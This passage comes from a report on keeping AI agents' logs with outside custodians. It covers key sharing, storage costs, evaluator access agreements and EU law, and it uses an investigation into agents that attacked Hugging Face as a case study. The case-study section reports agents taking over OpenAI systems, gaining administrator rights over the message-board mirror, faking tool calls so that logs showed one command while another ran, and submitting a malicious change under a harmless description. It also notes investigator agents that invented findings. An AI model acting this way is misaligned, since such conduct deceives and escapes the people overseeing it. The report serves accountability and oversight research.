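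| Before an email | The broker waits for the custodian's signed receipt for the decision to send it |
| Keys | Any two of the firm, the client and an arbitrator can open an entry; the custodian has no key |
| Grounds for access | The client's question about its own case, a mismatch between the two logs, or a court order |
| Objections | The firm has five working days to object, after which the arbitrator decides |
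| Retention | One year after the case closes, or until any dispute ends if that is later |
| Early deletion | The client or the arbitrator must agree |
| Alarm | The custodian alerts the firm and the client after three missed signals or a gap in the numbering |

Waiting for the receipt prevents the firm from backdating the decision, which Sharif's format alone would allow. If the custodian's system goes down, the agent can keep reading and summarising while the broker stores the entries, but it can't send emails until the system is back.

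The rule that any two parties can open an entry means that the firm can't block the client if the arbitrator sides with the client. (The firm keeps a readable copy of its own log, so the keys matter only for the custodian's copy.) A method called secret sharing makes this possible. Let *K* be the private key, *p* a large prime number and *a* a random number, and define

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* (mod *p*)

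where "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. The firm gets *f*(1), the client *f*(2) and the arbitrator *f*(3). Two points determine a line, so any two shares give *K*, while one share alone fits every possible key. With *p* = 11, *K* = 7 and *a* = 5, the shares are 1, 6 and 0. The firm and the client subtract their shares to find that *a* is 5, and then *K* = 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

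Reassembling the key *K* would allow every entry in the case to be decrypted. In a refinement called threshold decryption, each party uses its share to compute part of the decryption for one entry, and nobody assembles *K*. The client can then see the disputed email without getting the partner's private notes on other matters. The firm should use a different key for each client.

Someone also has to check that the entries are readable. Suppose the client picks five at random each month and has them opened, which makes 60 checks a year. If the firm has sent unreadable data in place of 10% of the entries, the chance of finding at least one unreadable entry in a year is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8%. If only 1% are unreadable, the chance is about 45%. The checks might not catch plausible false entries.

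A gap in the log entries isn't a reliable sign of a fault, because the case agent may have nothing to do all weekend. The broker and the gateway therefore each send a signed signal every minute with the number of entries so far, similar to the regular signals in Ganesan's design. If each signal had an independent 0.1% chance of being lost, one sender would lose between one and two a day, but would lose three in a row only about once in 1,900 years. Real network failures last longer than a minute, so outages would probably cause most alarms. The custodian should alert the client as well as the firm, because the firm could ignore an alarm that only it received.

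When the retention period ends, the custodian deletes the entries and two of the three parties destroy their shares of the key. The remaining share can't decrypt anything alone, so any copy the custodian forgot to delete stays unreadable. The rule on early deletion prevents the firm from using privacy law as a pretext to remove an embarrassing entry. Sharif's tombstones would allow such a removal.

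### Storage for a million events a day

The law firm's agents make 400 calls a day, but a large operator might record a million events. The table gives estimates of how much a custodian would have to store. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes for a structured entry. The other sizes and the 183-day retention period are assumptions.

| What the custodian stores | Size of each item | Per day | After 183 days |
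|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint every minute | 200 bytes (assumed) | 0.29 MB | 53 MB |
| Every structured entry | 512 bytes (measured) | 512 MB | 94 GB |
| Every entry with its full contents | 20 kB (assumed) | 20 GB | 3.7 TB |

Twenty kilobytes is roughly 3,000 words of plain text, so an agent that reads scanned exhibits would need far more. Two copies of the full contents would take about 7.3 terabytes, which would cost about $146 a month to store at an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Sending 20 gigabytes a day requires an average of only 1.9 megabits per second.

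Recording every request in full could multiply these figures, because the harness sends the model the whole list of messages at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 20 kilobytes, the full requests take 25.5 megabytes, compared with one megabyte if each message is recorded once.

Reading the logs costs much more than keeping them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, or about $300 per transcript, though many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

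### Breaches, fees and court orders

A custodian that serves many operators is an attractive target. Even METR, whose work depends on protecting AI companies' secrets, had two security incidents in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A thief who broke into a custodian with readable logs would get the documents, while one who broke into the case agent's custodian would get only encrypted entries with their times and sizes. Those details can still be revealing, since a burst of emails the night before a hearing suggests a settlement.

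The operator usually pays the custodian, which gives the custodian a reason not to annoy it. METR avoided the most direct form of this conflict by taking no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted the computing credits from OpenAI. For the case agent, the contract could require the firm to pay for the whole retention period in advance and get the client's consent before changing custodian. The client could also choose the custodian. Even with these measures, the custodian would still want to attract other law firms.

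A court or government agency may order the custodian to hand over the logs. If the custodian holds no key, it can supply only encrypted entries, and the court must send a second order to two of the parties that hold shares of the key, who can then argue that the documents are privileged. A custodian with readable logs could have to produce them, possibly without telling the firm. Sharing privileged documents with an outsider may also weaken the privilege in some jurisdictions, so the firm would need legal advice before letting a custodian hold readable logs.

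A court order can also help the client. It can require a custodian to keep log entries past their deletion date, and the custodian has less reason than the firm to lose them.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

In the Hugging Face investigation, the operator kept the records and outsiders had to negotiate for them. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July.

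Those dates left out the agents' earlier use of message boards, which began in May, and most of their takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the takeover is probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs.

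The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only on the third visit did they get a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

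The late data corrected a mistake in their account. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was usually the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. If OpenAI hadn't extended the original two days, the published report would probably have contained the error.

They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut off access to that model for its own researchers too. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. But they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and they say the company was forthcoming.

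With so little time, the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the attackers, to read most of the material. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of these agents lying, but doubt they would have noticed one.

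Even with more time, the investigators could not have confirmed that their copy of the message board was complete. The board was kept on a package mirror, and by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the mirror. OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so the agents could have deleted messages first. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed much, but can't rule it out. If the mirror had sent its entries to an outside custodian as it wrote them, the investigators could have compared the custodian's copy with OpenAI's.

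In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. The cases found were small tests and easy to spot. An outside custodian would have received the same false entries, and only a record made outside the container could have contradicted them. Sending the transcripts to the custodian as they were written might, however, have preserved some of the activity that disappeared from them when containers reset.

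### METR's proposals and the November agreements

In July, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considered necessary. In a separate October proposal for assessing unreleased models, METR called for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones.

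In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

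The table compares METR's two proposals with the agreements. The proposals cover somewhat different work, so the differences in access it shows are not breaches of contract.

| | METR's proposals | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved in an incident | Selected models, including some unreleased ones |
| Transcripts | Complete enough to reconstruct the incident | For METR, material from one large training run |
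| Training data | Search it for similar behaviour, and ideally retrain without parts of it | For Apollo, selected relevant data |
| Code | Comparable to an employee's access | Source code where an assessment needs it |
| Staff | Interviews | For Apollo, pre-approved staff, and others after involving OpenAI |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

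OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

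In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A complete log held by an outside party would be especially useful for that check, but the agreements don't provide one. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with records that OpenAI keeps.

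Anthropic went further in October by granting METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but argued that six researchers can't audit a leading AI company, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A custodian's staff would have the same problem if they tried to read everything they received.

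### Trade secrets and the right to publish

The companies defend secrecy mainly by arguing that evaluators could take one company's methods to a competitor. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the two outside researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building.

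A company protecting its secrets can also end up controlling what outside evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

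Critics reply that a trade secret may be evidence a reader needs. For instance, OpenAI removed some details about how it trained its research model from the investigators' report, and such details could help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The New York Times that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings and be protected from retaliation.

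Terms have varied widely within a few months:

| Work in 2026 | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Only a broad summary became public, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the report states whether important redactions remained unexplained |
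| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Apollo's assessment, from November | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The first row comes from METR (2026). The private report in the second row ran to 61 pages, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Anthropic didn't use its veto, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing. Apollo's terms are better than most because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

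A company can influence a report even when it redacts nothing. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Delaying publication is another way to control it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, provided that the agreement sets a deadline.

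Encrypting the logs would address part of the companies' concern, since the custodian couldn't read the logs and the key holders could open only the entries in dispute. They would still have to agree on who may publish the contents of those entries.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 21 requires the provider to give authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request.

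None of these articles requires an outside custodian or a log that reveals tampering. If an operator gives its only copy of a log to someone else, it is also arguable whether the log is still "under its control", so an operator that uses a custodian should keep a copy.

A six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough for some of the incidents of 2026. Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal after 84 days, which would have left about three months to examine the logs. If an incident were discovered after seven months, the relevant logs could already have been deleted.

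The duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The case agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on justice covers systems for courts and dispute resolution, and this agent works for one party's lawyers.

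ISO/IEC 24970 addresses the technical detail of logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, addresses that of logging, transparency and human oversight. Both standards are voluntary, so neither can by itself make outside custody a legal duty. A European standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act only after the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

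Illinois has chosen audits instead. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, the state's SB 315 will require developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. This requirement would not apply to the law firm. An audit also differs from custody because the auditor normally examines records that the company has kept, and the company may have lost some of them before the audit.

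### Custody in practice

There appears to be no public example of an operator sending its agents' complete logs to an outside custodian while the agents work. Nobody has therefore published figures for how often deliveries fail, what the service costs, or how often the custodian's copy exposes a false account.

In ordinary use, the closest thing to outside custody is a by-product of how agents run. A company that buys access to a language model sends the model every message its agent reads, and the provider may keep copies. Dai and colleagues found that these copies can be incomplete, and they cover only the traffic with the model. The provider may also delete them on its own schedule.

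The law firm could try the arrangement on a single case. Even if its agents made all 400 of their daily calls on that case, and each call's log took 20 kilobytes, the custodian would store only about 1.5 gigabytes over six months. Finding an arbitrator whom both the firm and the client trust would probably take more effort than storing the logs.
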